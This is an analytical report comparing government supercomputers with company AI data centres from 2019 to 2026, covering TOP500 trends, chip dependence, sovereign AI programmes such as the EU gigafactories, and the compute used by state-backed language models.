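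*China's LineShine Tops TOP500, Becomes World's Fastest Supercomputer* (MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, 2026) states that Nvidia "powers" over 400 of the 500 machines on the list. Only 275 of the 500 had accelerators of any make, so the figure must include many that use Nvidia's networking equipment with another company's processors.

Even Japan's place among the three is less secure than it looks. The country had six of the 38 fastest machines in June 2026, and all except Fugaku used Nvidia accelerators. RIKEN, which owns Fugaku, has added a machine built with Nvidia chips and plans to pair Nvidia accelerators with Fujitsu processors in Fugaku's successor.

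Counting chip factories would give an even smaller number, because TSMC in Taiwan makes Fugaku's main chips as well as AMD's and Nvidia's.

A country that loses access to American chips keeps the machine it has, as China kept the Intel processors in Tianhe-2. The loss starts to matter when that machine needs replacing, perhaps five or six years after its purchase. A country that doesn't make its own chips therefore has computing power for now, but cannot be sure of keeping up.

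### Europe's attempt to make its own

The European Union has tried to reduce its dependence on foreign chips since 2018, when it began funding the European Processor Initiative, a group of companies and laboratories. The French company SiPearl grew out of the project to produce its general-purpose processor, Rhea. Rhea was not ready when the JUPITER supercomputer opened with Nvidia chips.

Europe's second exascale machine, Alice Recoque in France, will also depend on an American supplier, AMD, which won the contract jointly with the French company Eviden in November 2025. A separate project called DARE, with a first budget of about €240 million, is developing European chips based on RISC-V, an instruction set that anyone can use without paying for a licence.

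Those sums are not obviously too small. The Energy Department gave six American companies $258 million for exascale research. But the American companies already had chips on the market and many other customers, and a processor designed for a few public machines does not. Suppose that designing a chip costs €300 million. JUPITER uses about 24,000 of Nvidia's GH200 packages. If a European chip sold only that many, each would have to recover

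€300 million / 24,000 = €12,500

Nvidia, which Epoch AI expects to make 5.9 million AI chips in 2026, would need to recover only about €50 on each.

The Japanese and Chinese governments accepted such costs and ordered whole machines built around domestic chips. Europe has usually used its own processor for a smaller part of the machine and bought the fast part from Nvidia or AMD. That gives scientists a better computer sooner, but leaves the European chip designer without a large first order.

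Europe has done better at the other stages of building a supercomputer. Eviden, under its Bull brand, assembled JUPITER, Italy's Leonardo and Spain's MareNostrum 5, and a machine at the French atomic energy commission links its Nvidia chips with a network that Bull designed. Rhea would bring only partial independence, since TSMC manufactures it and its cores are licensed from Arm.

### Oil and cloud companies

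Governments are no longer the only owners near the top. In November 2002, the highest-ranked company machine was 42nd, owned by an unnamed American energy company. In June 2026, companies owned or operated 11 of the 25 fastest machines, including three of the top ten (two from the energy company Eni, and Microsoft's Eagle). Energy companies use such machines to turn seismic echoes into images of the rock under a drilling site. Most of the other company machines in the top 25 belong to cloud, AI or chip companies.

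Excluding company-owned machines would not change the 2026 count of countries at the one-tenth threshold, because Italy also has Leonardo, a public machine. At the one-twentieth threshold, it would remove the Netherlands, whose entry belongs to the cloud company Nebius. Counting machines by the owner's country instead of the host country would add the United Arab Emirates, because Core42, an Abu Dhabi company, owns a 156-petaflop/s machine in Buffalo, New York.

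### Whether the machines repay their cost

The evidence on the economic return from supercomputing is poor. The market research firm IDC published the best-known study in 2013, with funding from the Energy Department. It collected case studies and calculated that each dollar invested in supercomputing brought in hundreds of dollars of revenue. Organisations with a success to report were more likely to supply a case, and IDC counted revenue that also depended on factories, staff and sales as a return on computing. It did not compare these organisations with similar ones that had spent the money on something else. The result shows that some projects paid off handsomely, but it is not a reliable estimate of the average return and is very weak evidence about the return on a national flagship.

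Companies that spend their own money provide better evidence. Eni put HPC6 on the list in 2024 and followed it with a faster machine in 2026, which suggests it found the first worth having. ExxonMobil and Brazil's Petrobras also have machines among the 40 fastest. But an oil company can compare the price of a computer with the cost of drilling a dry well, while a government paying for climate models or particle physics has no such figure. Nobody has produced a convincing estimate of the return on government machines used for this research.

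## Company AI data centres outgrow government machines, 2019–2026

In mid-2023, the US government's Frontier was still the fastest known computer for AI work. By November 2026, SpaceX's Colossus 2 had nearly 80 times Frontier's AI capacity.

Pilz and colleagues published the most detailed record of this change, a dataset of about 500 AI data centres, in April 2025. Epoch AI has since extended parts of it.

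### How the researchers found the sites

Pilz and colleagues included a system if it stood on one campus, used chips suited to AI and had at least 1% of the leading system's speed when it opened. They ran automated Google searches for phrases such as "AI supercomputer" and "GPU cluster", covering January 2019 to early 2025 in 12-day windows. The searches found more than 20,000 websites. An OpenAI model extracted names and chip counts from them, producing about 2,500 candidates, which the researchers checked by hand. They added machines from the TOP500 and from published accounts of AI training, and two analysts searched for Chinese sites in Chinese.

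The dataset has 501 systems from 2019 onwards and 225 older ones. After removing planned sites, doubtful entries and likely duplicates, the researchers used 470 systems to calculate each country's and sector's share. They calculated growth rates from the 57 systems that ranked among the world's ten fastest when they opened.

The dataset covers only an estimated 10–20% of the world's AI computing capacity, and the coverage is uneven. It includes about 43% of Meta's capacity, 20% of Microsoft's, 10% of Amazon's and none of Apple's. It also includes at least a fifth of all H100 chips but less than 4% of the AI chips Google designs for itself.

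Governments usually announce their machines, so the dataset probably overstates their share. Public systems made up about 15% of its total capacity in 2025. If the researchers had found every public system in the world, and their dataset covered 15% of all AI capacity, the true public share would be

0.15 × 0.15 ≈ 2%

The real figure is presumably somewhere between 2% and 15%, which makes the shift towards companies larger than the published shares suggest.

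Newer data cover more of the world. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* describes 86 sites that held an estimated 44% of global AI capacity in September 2026. It relies on satellite images and building permits, so it can measure sites whose owners publish little.

### Companies take the lead

AI capacity is easiest to compare in H100-equivalents, meaning a system's speed divided by that of one Nvidia H100 in the same number format. An H100 has a theoretical peak of about 990 teraflop/s at 16 bits. The table gives H100-equivalents for the leading systems that Pilz and colleagues identified.

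| Date | Leading system | Owner | H100-equivalents | Power, megawatts | Hardware cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2019 and June 2020 | Summit | US government | 3,500 | 13 | $200 million |
| June 2021 | OceanLight | Chinese government | 6,000 | Not known | Not known |
| June 2022 and June 2023 | Frontier | US government | 14,600 | 40 | $600 million |
| June 2024 | GenAI 2024a | Meta | 24,600 | 40 | $900 million |
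| March 2025 | Colossus | xAI | 200,000 | 300 | $7 billion |

Meta's system had fewer chips than Frontier, but each was much faster at AI arithmetic. Less than a year later, Colossus had eight times the capacity of Meta's system. The cost of Colossus is an estimate based on chip prices, and the researchers expect such estimates to be within a factor of three of the true cost in nine cases out of ten.

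Between 2019 and early 2025, the 16-bit speed of the leading systems grew 2.5-fold a year, because each year they used about 1.6 times as many chips and each chip was about 1.6 times as fast. Their hardware cost grew 1.9-fold a year, and their power use doubled every year.

The leading company systems grew by a factor of 2.7 a year (90% range 2.5 to 2.9), while those of governments and universities grew by a factor of 1.9 a year (1.6 to 2.2).

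Growth has probably sped up since then. Epoch AI finds that the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or grown about 3.3-fold a year. The power record has doubled every ten months. The apparent acceleration could partly come from a change of method, because these figures cover only the largest site, while the earlier ones cover the top ten.

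The private share of the dataset's total capacity rose from less than 40% in 2019 to about 80% in 2025. The public share fell from about 60% to 15%, with mixed ownership making up the rest. According to Epoch AI, total capacity grew 2.7-fold a year in the private sector and 1.8-fold in the public sector. If both rates continued until December 2026, the public share would now be below 10%.

A separate estimate is based on the chips each company has acquired, so it does not depend on finding individual sites. Epoch AI calculates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. The 71% does not include SpaceX or any Chinese company.

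### Three quarters in the United States

In March 2025 the United States hosted about 75% of the 16-bit capacity in the dataset and China about 15%, compared with 70% and 20% in early 2019. China's share rose to about 40% in early 2022, but Pilz and colleagues do not know whether that rise was real, because adding one large system to such an incomplete dataset can change the shares considerably.

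The size of the American lead also depends on the number format used to measure speed. At 16 bits, the American systems were nearly five times as fast as the Chinese ones. When each chip is counted at its fastest AI format, the United States had 850,000 H100-equivalents and China had 110,000, nearly eight times as many for the United States. The second method favours newer chips that run faster at 8 bits, and China had fewer of them.

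No comparable split by host country is available for late 2026, but chip ownership gives a rough check. xAI's two Colossus sites held about 550,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), or nearly 3% of the roughly 20 million sold worldwide. Adding this to the five companies' 71% means American companies owned at least 74%. Some of their chips are abroad, so this is not the share located in the United States, but it gives little reason to think American dominance has weakened.

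Britain, Germany and Japan, all with strong records in supercomputing, held only marginal shares in 2025. The whole European Union had about 50,000 H100-equivalents in the dataset. Germany's JUPITER later added about 24,000, since each of its Nvidia packages contains one chip of the H100 generation. JUPITER's Linpack score is 45% of LineShine's, but its AI capacity is only about 2% of Colossus 2's.

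Britain falls even further behind when machines are compared by capacity instead of Linpack score. Isambard-AI uses the same Nvidia packages as JUPITER and, judging by its Linpack score, has about 5,000 of them. That score is just under one tenth of the leading one, but Isambard-AI has less than half a percent of the capacity of the largest AI site.

### El Capitan, LineShine and Colossus 2

Pilz and colleagues considered El Capitan the largest public AI system in March 2025. It was equivalent to 44,000 H100s, or about one for each of its AMD processors, and had 22% of the speed of Colossus.

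LineShine's 16-bit peak has to be estimated. If its speed doubles each time the length of the numbers halves, it runs four times as fast at 16 bits as at 64, so

4 × 2.736 exaflop/s = 10.9 exaflop/s

(10.9 × 10^18) / (9.9 × 10^14) ≈ 11,000 H100-equivalents

This figure may be too low. Chips commonly run 16-bit arithmetic at half their 8-bit speed, and half of LineShine's 8-bit peak would equal about 20,000 H100s.

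Epoch AI's comparison with Huawei's Horinger site implies that Colossus 2 had about 1.1 million H100-equivalents in November 2026. Its owner was aiming for about 1.4 million. In Epoch AI's data on two similar planned projects, an Oracle system with 131,072 Nvidia B200 chips would cost about $6.6 billion and an Atlanta site with 300,000 would cost about $13 billion. These projects would cost $43,000 to $50,000 per chip, including servers and networking. At those prices, the hardware for Colossus 2, with roughly 450,000 chips, would cost between $19 billion and $23 billion.

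| | El Capitan | LineShine | Colossus 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main chips | 45,000 | 45,360 | About 450,000 |
| H100-equivalents at 16 bits | 44,000 | 11,000 to 20,000 | About 1.1 million |
| Relative to Colossus 2 | 4% | 1% to 2% | 100% |
| Power, megawatts | 29.7 | 42.2 | 946 |
| Hardware cost | $600 million | Not known | About $20 billion |

The power figures for the two supercomputers come from their Linpack runs, while Epoch AI's figure for Colossus 2 is the capacity available to its computing equipment. Buildings and cooling would add about $10 billion to the cost of a site this size.

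El Capitan cost about $14,000 per H100-equivalent and Colossus 2 about $18,000. The American government therefore seems to get at least as much AI capacity for its money as SpaceX, even though El Capitan is older and its designers also needed fast double-precision arithmetic. Discounts may help, because companies have historically paid 1.5 to 2 times as much for chips as American national laboratories have. Colossus 2 has more capacity because SpaceX spent roughly 30 times as much on it.

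### Why El Capitan fell from 22% to 4%

The growth rates for leading public and company systems give a forecast of how El Capitan's position should have changed. March 2025 to December 2026 is 1.75 years, so a public leader that kept to its trend would have

22% × (1.9 / 2.7)^1.75 ≈ 12%

of the largest company site's speed. El Capitan has about 4% of the speed of Colossus 2. Even combining the slowest public growth rate in the researchers' range with the fastest company rate gives about 8%.

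The forecast was accurate for companies but too high for governments. At 2.7-fold a year, the leading company site should have grown 5.7-fold, and Colossus 2 has about 5.7 times the capacity of Colossus. Governments needed a machine with about 135,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2026 to stay on trend, but El Capitan has hardly changed, and LineShine has less AI capacity than El Capitan.

Timing accounts for some of the difference. El Capitan had been on the list for only four months at the time of the March 2025 comparison. Governments replace such machines every few years, so public systems fall behind between purchases and catch up a little with each new one. But a replacement for El Capitan would have to be three times as fast just to bring the public leader back to 12%.

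El Capitan's fall from 22% to 4% of the speed of the largest company system could matter for training. Pilz and colleagues found that, between 2019 and 2025, the largest company systems were consistently about ten times as fast as the biggest training runs required. On that basis, El Capitan had roughly twice the speed needed for the largest run in March 2025, but less than half the speed needed by late 2026. This comparison leaves out the experiments that come before the final training run. It also assumes that the laboratory would stop its weapons work for months.

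Comparing single sites understates the companies' lead, because a company can own or rent many sites. OpenAI had access to about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI, nearly 40 times El Capitan's capacity. Google owned about five million, although its AI laboratory probably used less than half of them. Developers have also reportedly trained some models, including Google's Gemini 1.0 and OpenAI's GPT-4.5, across several sites, so the largest site no longer limits the size of training runs.

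### How fast the TOP500 leader has grown

Pilz and colleagues contrast the 2.5-fold yearly growth of AI systems with 1.45-fold growth for the TOP500 leader between 1994 and 2023. They took the second figure from a 2024 paper by Benhari and colleagues, which gives a doubling time of 1.87 years. The lists themselves show faster growth. The top score rose from 59.7 gigaflop/s in June 1993 to 2.198 exaflop/s in June 2026, so the yearly growth was

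(2.198 × 10^18 / 5.97 × 10^10)^(1/33) ≈ 1.70

The different dates do not explain the discrepancy. The top score grew 1.76-fold a year between June 1994 and June 2022. If it had grown 1.45-fold a year, the leading machine of 2022 would have reached less than 5 petaflop/s, which Japan's K computer had already passed in 2011.

The likelier explanation is that growth slowed after 2013:

| Period | Top Linpack score | Growth per year |
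|---|---|---|
| June 1993 to June 2013 | 59.7 gigaflop/s to 33.86 petaflop/s | 1.94-fold |
| June 2013 to June 2022 | 33.86 petaflop/s to 1.102 exaflop/s | 1.47-fold |
| June 2022 to June 2026 | 1.102 exaflop/s to 2.198 exaflop/s | 1.19-fold |

A rate of 1.45-fold a year therefore describes the decade before 2023 fairly well, but 1.7-fold is the better figure for the whole period since 1994. The most relevant period for a comparison with AI data centres starts in 2019, when Summit led with 149 petaflop/s. From then until June 2026, the top score grew 1.47-fold a year.

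The choice does not affect the paper's conclusion, because the leading AI systems grew faster than the TOP500 leader did even in its best two decades. However, the comparison is between the AI systems' theoretical 16-bit speed and the TOP500 leader's measured 64-bit speed, so some of the gap reflects what engineers chose to speed up.

### Revenue pays for the next machine

Government supercomputers produce research, forecasts and weapons assessments, none of which brings in money for a successor, so the laboratory has to ask its legislature to fund the next machine. AI companies can sell what their computers produce, or use it to persuade investors to pay for more computers.

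Pilz and colleagues describe a cycle that began in the early 2020s, when companies used models such as OpenAI's GPT-3 in commercial products. The products attracted users and investment, which paid for larger data centres. The larger data centres produced better models, which attracted more users.

Colossus shows how quickly a site can now pay for itself. In 2026 the AI company Anthropic agreed to rent the whole original site and part of Colossus 2 for up to $15 billion a year. A year's rent could exceed the cost of the original hardware, estimated at $7 billion in March 2025, although the rent also covers some newer chips and Epoch AI notes that Anthropic may be paying well above the usual price.

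Anthropic could consider such a price because its sales were rising fast. Its annualised revenue (current sales projected over a full year) rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026. OpenAI's president testified that the company would spend $50 billion on computing that year, three times as much as in 2025.

Much of the money for AI data centres came from older businesses. Google and Meta earn most of their revenue from advertising, and they also use AI chips to choose which posts and advertisements people see. Amazon, Microsoft and Google already rented out ordinary computing, and together held 68% of the world cloud market in 2019. All four companies are American, which helps explain why AI computing became concentrated in the United States once companies rather than governments were paying for it.

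Worldwide spending on AI chips and data centres was approaching $1 trillion a year in May 2026, or nearly 1% of the world's economic output. The US Energy Department had spent less than $300 million a year on its three exascale machines.

Revenue does not yet cover all of this spending. In June 2026 Epoch AI projected that the combined investment of Microsoft, Amazon, Google's parent company Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter. The companies would then need to borrow or draw on savings to keep building at the same pace. Their investment depends partly on expected sales and could slow if these do not arrive.

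### Why only 27 new systems joined the list

The November 2026 list had 27 new machines, a record low "by a wide margin", according to TOP500 (2026). The combined Linpack score of all 500 machines rose by only 4.4% in six months, to 19.57 exaflop/s.

The list's organisers think AI explains the low number of new systems. According to 翁, they told the technology publication Network World that more and more new hardware was going into large AI clusters and that growth had moved to "AI factories". Shilov (2026) makes the same link in *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown*.

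The organisers are clearly right about where the hardware went. About 21,000 H100s, running at the speed per chip that Microsoft's Eagle achieved on Linpack, would match the list's entire six-month growth. Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock of AI chips tripled in 2025 to about 20 million H100-equivalents, an average increase of more than 36,000 a day. The list's growth is net of machines that dropped off, but the difference in scale is enormous.

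It is less clear that a shortage of hardware kept new systems off the list. The slowest machine on it scored 2.857 petaflop/s. At Eagle's rate, the number of H100s needed to match that is

(2.857 × 10^15) / (3.9 × 10^13) ≈ 73 chips

The chips for a qualifying cluster would cost about $2.6 million at the original Colossus's price per chip. AI companies almost certainly have enough chips for thousands of such clusters, so they could fill the list many times over.

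AI demand may also have delayed purchases by universities and laboratories. The price of renting AI chips rose by about 30% in early 2026, which suggests that supply was tight. A public buyer with a fixed budget would have to accept a smaller machine or keep its old one longer. However, the price rise does not show that any buyer delayed or cancelled an order.

Two other causes are unrelated to AI demand. China, once a major source of new entries, had largely stopped submitting systems, and its total on the list was already falling before Nvidia's AI sales jumped in 2023. The American laboratories had also recently finished replacing their largest machines. The Next Platform calculated that the 45 new entries of November 2025 added only about a third as much capacity as those of November 2024, which included El Capitan.

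## Governments build and buy AI compute, 2023–2026

As companies pulled ahead, many governments sought to secure AI computing for their own countries, usually under the name "sovereign AI". Some own their machines, as governments have long owned supercomputers. Others support private sites, buy chips or cloud time, or invite foreign companies to build data centres in their countries.

### The CNAS index of 185 projects

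*The Rise of Sovereign AI*, an index from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security, lists 185 projects as of June 2026. A project qualifies if a government backs it, ties it explicitly to national strategic interests and puts "material public investment" into domestic computing, models or data. Computing infrastructure accounts for 59% of the projects, models for 32% and data for 9%. Governments announced more infrastructure projects in the first three months of 2026 than in all of 2024.

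Governments say they want to protect sensitive data, create jobs, get models that suit local languages and depend less on the United States and China. The University of Bristol's *UK Sovereign AI* illustrates this dependence with the example of British firms that had begun building on a foreign frontier model and lost access to it overnight because of a decision in another country.

The money is far more concentrated than the projects. The United Arab Emirates and Japan account for nearly two thirds of the disclosed investment, and the ten largest spenders for about 90%. Other countries' totals rarely exceed a few hundred million dollars, roughly the price of one leading supercomputer. These sums mix announcements, signed contracts and money already spent, so they are a poor measure of how much compute is running. The number of projects is also a poor measure of capacity, because a French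 machine with 112 accelerators and a national cloud each count as one project.

More than three fifths of the projects have a disclosed foreign partner, and four fifths of those involve an American company. Nvidia supplies chips for 45% of the infrastructure projects. CNAS argues that a national data centre reduces a country's reliance on American cloud companies but leaves it reliant on American chips. The share of projects with no disclosed foreign partner has risen from 31% to 37% since April 2026, though some of these may have undisclosed suppliers.

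### Machines that governments pay for and run

Isambard-AI in Bristol shows that a government can get a moderately sized machine funded, built and running in under two years. Britain confirmed the funding in late 2023, and users started work in August 2025, according to the University of Bristol's *Inside the UK's most powerful AI supercomputer*. The university runs the machine, which Hewlett Packard Enterprise built with 5,448 Nvidia chips. It cost £225 million, and TechFinitive's *UK unveils its AI supercomputer* reports another £75 million for five years of running costs.

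Britain plans to expand its public AI computing twentyfold by 2030, according to Computer Weekly. Twenty times Isambard-AI would be about 110,000 H100-equivalents, a tenth of what SpaceX's Colossus 2 had in November 2026. A £750 million machine due in 2030 is to provide part of the increase. In the meantime, the government has paid £36 million for new chips at Cambridge, where the university opened Zenith, a state-funded machine built with AMD and Dell, in 2026.

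The European Union's equivalent is a network of 19 "AI factories" in 16 countries. Each combines a supercomputer with free technical help for start-ups and small companies. The EuroHPC fund puts the total investment at €2.6 billion, an average of about €137 million per site. Some sites use existing machines until new ones arrive.

LUMI-AI in Finland, one of the larger new machines, is expected to open in 2027 with AMD accelerators. EuroHPC JU signed a €387.8 million contract for it, including maintenance, with the French company Bull in August 2026 (EuroHPC JU, 2026). EuroHPC pays half, and a consortium of Finland, Czechia, Denmark, Estonia, Norway and Poland pays the rest. Norway is paying only €20.4 million, but Sigma2's *Norway joins LUMI-AI, Europe's new AI supercomputer* (2026) says LUMI-AI will give Norwegian users more computing power than their country's largest machine.

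EuroHPC expects LUMI-AI to have ten times the AI capacity of the present LUMI. LUMI uses the same accelerators as Frontier and has 28% of its Linpack score, so a rough estimate is

10 × 0.28 × 14,600 ≈ 41,000 H100-equivalents

That would put LUMI-AI close to El Capitan, the largest American government machine, and at about 4% of Colossus 2.

The United States started a larger programme in November 2025, when President Trump ordered the Energy Department to lead the Genesis Mission, a project to speed up scientific research with AI. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes that the mission's backers compared its ambition to that of the Manhattan Project. The department had already agreed with Nvidia and Oracle on two machines for Argonne National Laboratory, Equinox with 10,000 Blackwell chips and Solstice with 100,000. It had also agreed with AMD on Lux, a machine for Oak Ridge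 that reached the TOP500 in November 2026.

At 2.5 H100-equivalents per chip, Solstice would have a capacity of about 250,000 H100-equivalents, nearly six times El Capitan's. It has not appeared in the TOP500's top ten. The department announced it as a partnership that would draw on company investment, so it would fit somewhere between a government machine and a private site with a government customer.

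### Europe's gigafactories

The European Commission wants seven much larger sites, called AI gigafactories, which companies would build and own. In June 2025 it received 76 expressions of interest covering 60 sites. *Overwhelming response as 76 respondents express interest in the European AI Gigafactories* (European Commission, 2025) called the number well beyond the Commission's expectations. The formal call for bids came more than a year later, on 30 July 2026.

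Each site must open at a minimum size and then expand. The chip counts below are in H100-equivalents and come from preliminary slides, EuroHPC JU's *Info session AI Gigafactories* (2026). Agence Europe's *European Commission launches call for tenders to create several AI Gigafactories* reports the same numbers for the final call, but as counts of high-performance processors.

| | Medium sites | Large sites |
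|---|---|---|
| Number planned | Up to 4 | Up to 3 |
| Minimum chips at opening | 25,000 | 40,000 |
| Minimum chips after expansion | 75,000 | 100,000 |
| EU money per site at opening | €100 million | €200 million |
| EU money per site for expansion | €400 million | €800 million |

Participating countries must at least match the EU's money, so the public total could reach €10 billion. Governments will commit in advance to buying computing time rather than give grants, which lets the owner show lenders that part of its future income is secure. Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU's AI Gigafactories* (2026), a critical article from a European policy group, explains that the EU's purchases cannot exceed 17% of the cost of a site's computing equipment. With matching national money, the public share would be about a third.

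If all seven sites reach only the minimum, they will have

4 × 75,000 + 3 × 100,000 = 600,000 H100-equivalents

or 55% of the capacity of Colossus 2 in November 2026. The budget suggests something bigger. For €5 billion of EU money to stay within the 17% limit, the equipment must cost at least €29 billion, or about $33 billion. At the $18,000 per H100-equivalent estimated for Colossus 2, that would buy about 1.85 million. The larger figure depends on private investors providing around €20 billion.

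Only the first €1 billion of EU money is secure. The other €4 billion depends on the EU budget that starts in 2028, which governments have not yet agreed on.

Bids were originally due on 12 November 2026. On 22 October, Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026) reported that the Commission had received none and had extended the deadline to 3 December. The absence of bids is weak evidence of a lack of interest, because companies often submit large bids at the last moment. Two weeks later, EuroHPC extended the deadline for medium sites again, to 4 February 2027. EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026) explains that countries needed more time to approve their share of the money.

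National commitments are small compared with what AI companies spend. France has promised to buy €100 million of computing time. Portugal's bid for a site at Sines could receive up to €200 million in Portuguese public money, according to The Portugal Brief's *Portugal Has Until 12 November to File Its Sines Bid* (2026). The head of the Luso-German Chamber of Commerce said German investors were watching but worried about bureaucracy.

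EuroHPC expects to choose winners in early 2027 and wants the sites to open within 18 months, so the first could be running in the second half of 2028.

Owners will have to find buyers for the rest of their computing time, and the rules let them sell it to the big American cloud companies. Open Future objects that Europe wants to depend less on these companies. The Commission's approach is defensible if European demand later grows enough to fill the sites, since they may not get built without a large early customer. But in the first years, a good part of Europe's sovereign capacity could be serving American companies' customers.

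### Buying chips and cloud time

A government can get computing quickly by paying a company that already knows how to run it. Abu Dhabi's government uses more than 4,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips in a cloud that the American company Oracle operates inside the emirate so that sensitive data stays there. These chips are equivalent to at least 10,000 H100s.

CNAS gives this project a budget of $3.54 billion, far too much for the chips alone. 4,000 Blackwell chips would cost at most $200 million at the $43,000 to $50,000 per chip estimated for large American sites. The budget equals the 13 billion dirhams that Abu Dhabi set aside for its whole digital government strategy for 2025 to 2027, which also covers software and services. This entry could therefore overstate the UAE's spending on AI computing by more than $3 billion.

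South Korea's government budgeted about 1.5 trillion won (roughly $1 billion) in 2025 for some 13,000 Nvidia chips, which Korean cloud companies would buy and operate. India also relies on private cloud companies. By late 2025 its government had arranged access to about 38,000 of their chips and was subsidising the price, so researchers and start-ups could rent one for around 65 rupees (less than a dollar) an hour.

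These purchases avoid years of construction, but they spread the chips over several sites and many users. India's 38,000 chips outnumber JUPITER's, but no Indian developer can use them all as one machine.

### Hosting foreign companies

The cheapest way for a government to get a large AI site is to have another party fund it. According to Stanford HAI, OpenAI has agreed partnerships under its Stargate data centre programme with the UAE, Britain, Argentina, South Korea, India and Norway. Nvidia often works with a national telephone company, which builds the site and rents out the chips.

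The UAE project is the largest of these. G42, an Abu Dhabi company with close ties to the ruling family, is building a one-gigawatt site for OpenAI. The site's power capacity is slightly larger than that of Colossus 2. The companies planned to open the first 200 megawatts in 2026.

A host government can tax and inspect a foreign company's AI computing site, and perhaps seize it in an emergency, but it cannot decide which models the tenant trains, and the chips arrive only if the US government allows their export. Such a site therefore counts as state-backed here only if the host government owns it or pays for most of it.

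### Carnegie's model of where companies build

*The Compute Coalition*, a study for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), found that speed matters more than the cheap electricity or tax breaks governments often use to attract data centres. The study modelled the same 100-megawatt site in ten countries, accounting for construction, chips, electricity, taxes and expected revenue over 12 years, plus the value of the business at the end. In the United States, the site is worth about $10 billion. The table shows how much various changes would reduce that value.

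| Change to the American site | Loss of value |
|---|---|
| Opening one year late | $543 million |
| Doubling the price of electricity | $441 million |
| Losing typical state tax breaks | $338 million |
| A 20% tariff on servers, partly passed on to the buyer | $172 million |
| A hot climate, which raises cooling costs | $60 million |

Electricity matters less than many officials expect because chips and other computing equipment make up 70% to 80% of the construction cost and sell for similar prices everywhere. The site earns nearly $200 million a month once full. A year's delay costs much less than a year's revenue because it mostly postpones the income and because the owner usually buys the chips near the end of construction.

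Going from approval to first operation takes about 22 months in the UAE, 24 in the United States, 34 in Britain, 40 in South Korea and 42 in Germany. These times largely determine the ranking, with the UAE first, the United States second and Germany last. If the American site opened a year later, the United States would fall to fifth.

The researchers estimated the UAE's position before accounting for the 2026 war between the United States and Iran. A drone hit an Amazon data centre in the region, and Iran's military threatened the Stargate site. If a long war delayed construction by a year and raised insurance and shipping costs, a site in the UAE would be worth 7.8% less than an American one, and the country would rank sixth.

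The model is good evidence that a government should shorten its queues for permits and grid connections before it offers subsidies. It does less to explain why three quarters of AI capacity is in the United States. In normal times a site in the UAE is worth only 3.5% more than an American one, while a 5% rise in revenue adds 8.5% to a site's value anywhere. With differences between countries this small, data centres should be spread across many of them. But the model assumes that the owner can get chips and find customers, advantages that American companies have and most governments lack.

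The model also helps explain Europe's difficulty with the gigafactories. In June 2025, the Commission received 76 expressions of interest, and OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, received its first Nvidia chips. By December, the Abilene site was running about 100,000 Nvidia GB200s, according to Phillips-Robins and colleagues, while the Commission was still preparing its call for bids.

### The largest state-backed machines

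By Stanford HAI's count, Europe and Central Asia had 44 public or partly public AI clusters in 2025, up from three in 2018. China had 85, North America 41, the rest of East Asia and the Pacific 27, Latin America eight, the Middle East and North Africa three, and South Asia two. Few of these are large. The table lists each region's largest state-backed machine that was running in late 2026 and whose capacity can be estimated from public figures.

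| Region | Machine | H100-equivalents | Relative to Colossus 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| North America | El Capitan, US | 44,000 | 4% |
| Europe | JUPITER, Germany | 24,000 | 2% |
| China | LineShine | 11,000 to 20,000 | 1% to 2% |
| Middle East | Abu Dhabi's government cloud | At least 10,000 | 0.9% |
| East Asia outside China | HANGANG, South Korea | About 8,600 | 0.8% |

The figure for HANGANG is an estimate based on the Linpack speed per chip of Isambard-AI, which uses the same hardware. The Chinese entry is the least certain, because state-owned telephone companies also run AI data centres and publish little about them.

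Colossus 2 has about ten times the AI capacity of all five machines together and 25 times that of El Capitan. The gap between government and company machines is narrower within China, where Huawei's Horinger site has four to seven times LineShine's AI capacity.

### Have state machines produced frontier models?

No state-owned computer has yet produced a model that matched the best of its time. Comparing the arithmetic used in training shows how far behind these efforts were. For each token (a word or piece of a word) in the training text, a model does about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. The total is therefore roughly

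6 × parameters × tokens

Switzerland's Apertus is the best recent example. Two universities, in Zurich and Lausanne, and the Swiss national supercomputing centre released it in September 2025. Its larger version has 70 billion parameters, and the team trained it on 15 trillion tokens using up to 4,096 of the Nvidia chips in Alps, the national supercomputer. The calculation gives

6 × (70 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 6.3 × 10^24 operations

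The table compares each of four government-backed models with a leading company model from the same period. The totals for GPT-4 and Grok 4 are Epoch AI's estimates, since their developers published none.

| Model | Computer | Training operations | Leading model | Share of its total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM, 2022 | Jean Zay, owned by the French state | 3.9 × 10^23 | Google's PaLM, 2.5 × 10^24 | 15% |
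| Falcon 180B, 2023 | Chips rented from Amazon by an Abu Dhabi state institute | 3.8 × 10^24 | OpenAI's GPT-4, 2.1 × 10^25 | 18% |
| Apertus 70B, 2025 | Alps, owned by the Swiss state | 6.3 × 10^24 | xAI's Grok 4, 5 × 10^26 | 1% |
| A.X K1, early 2026 | Chips bought by SK Telecom | 2.0 × 10^24 | xAI's Grok 4, 5 × 10^26 | 0.4% |

The telephone company SK Telecom led the development of A.X K1 under a South Korean government programme, but bought the 1,536 Nvidia H200 GPUs itself. The model uses only 33 billion of its 519 billion parameters for each token, so training it took less computation than its size suggests.

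Apertus did about as well as older models of its size on a set of standard multiple-choice tests. Its developers reported an average of 67.5%, compared with 67.3% for Meta's Llama 3.1 70B and 69.8% for Alibaba's Qwen2.5 72B. Both of those models were about a year old by then, and neither was the best available even when new. Apertus was weaker at mathematics and programming, where the leading companies were improving fastest.

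### What was missing besides chips

A shortage of chips explains only part of this gap. Alps has about 10,800 chips. If a training run used 40% of their peak 16-bit speed, the whole machine could do in 90 days

10,800 × (9.9 × 10^14) × 0.4 × (7.8 × 10^6 seconds) ≈ 3.3 × 10^25 operations

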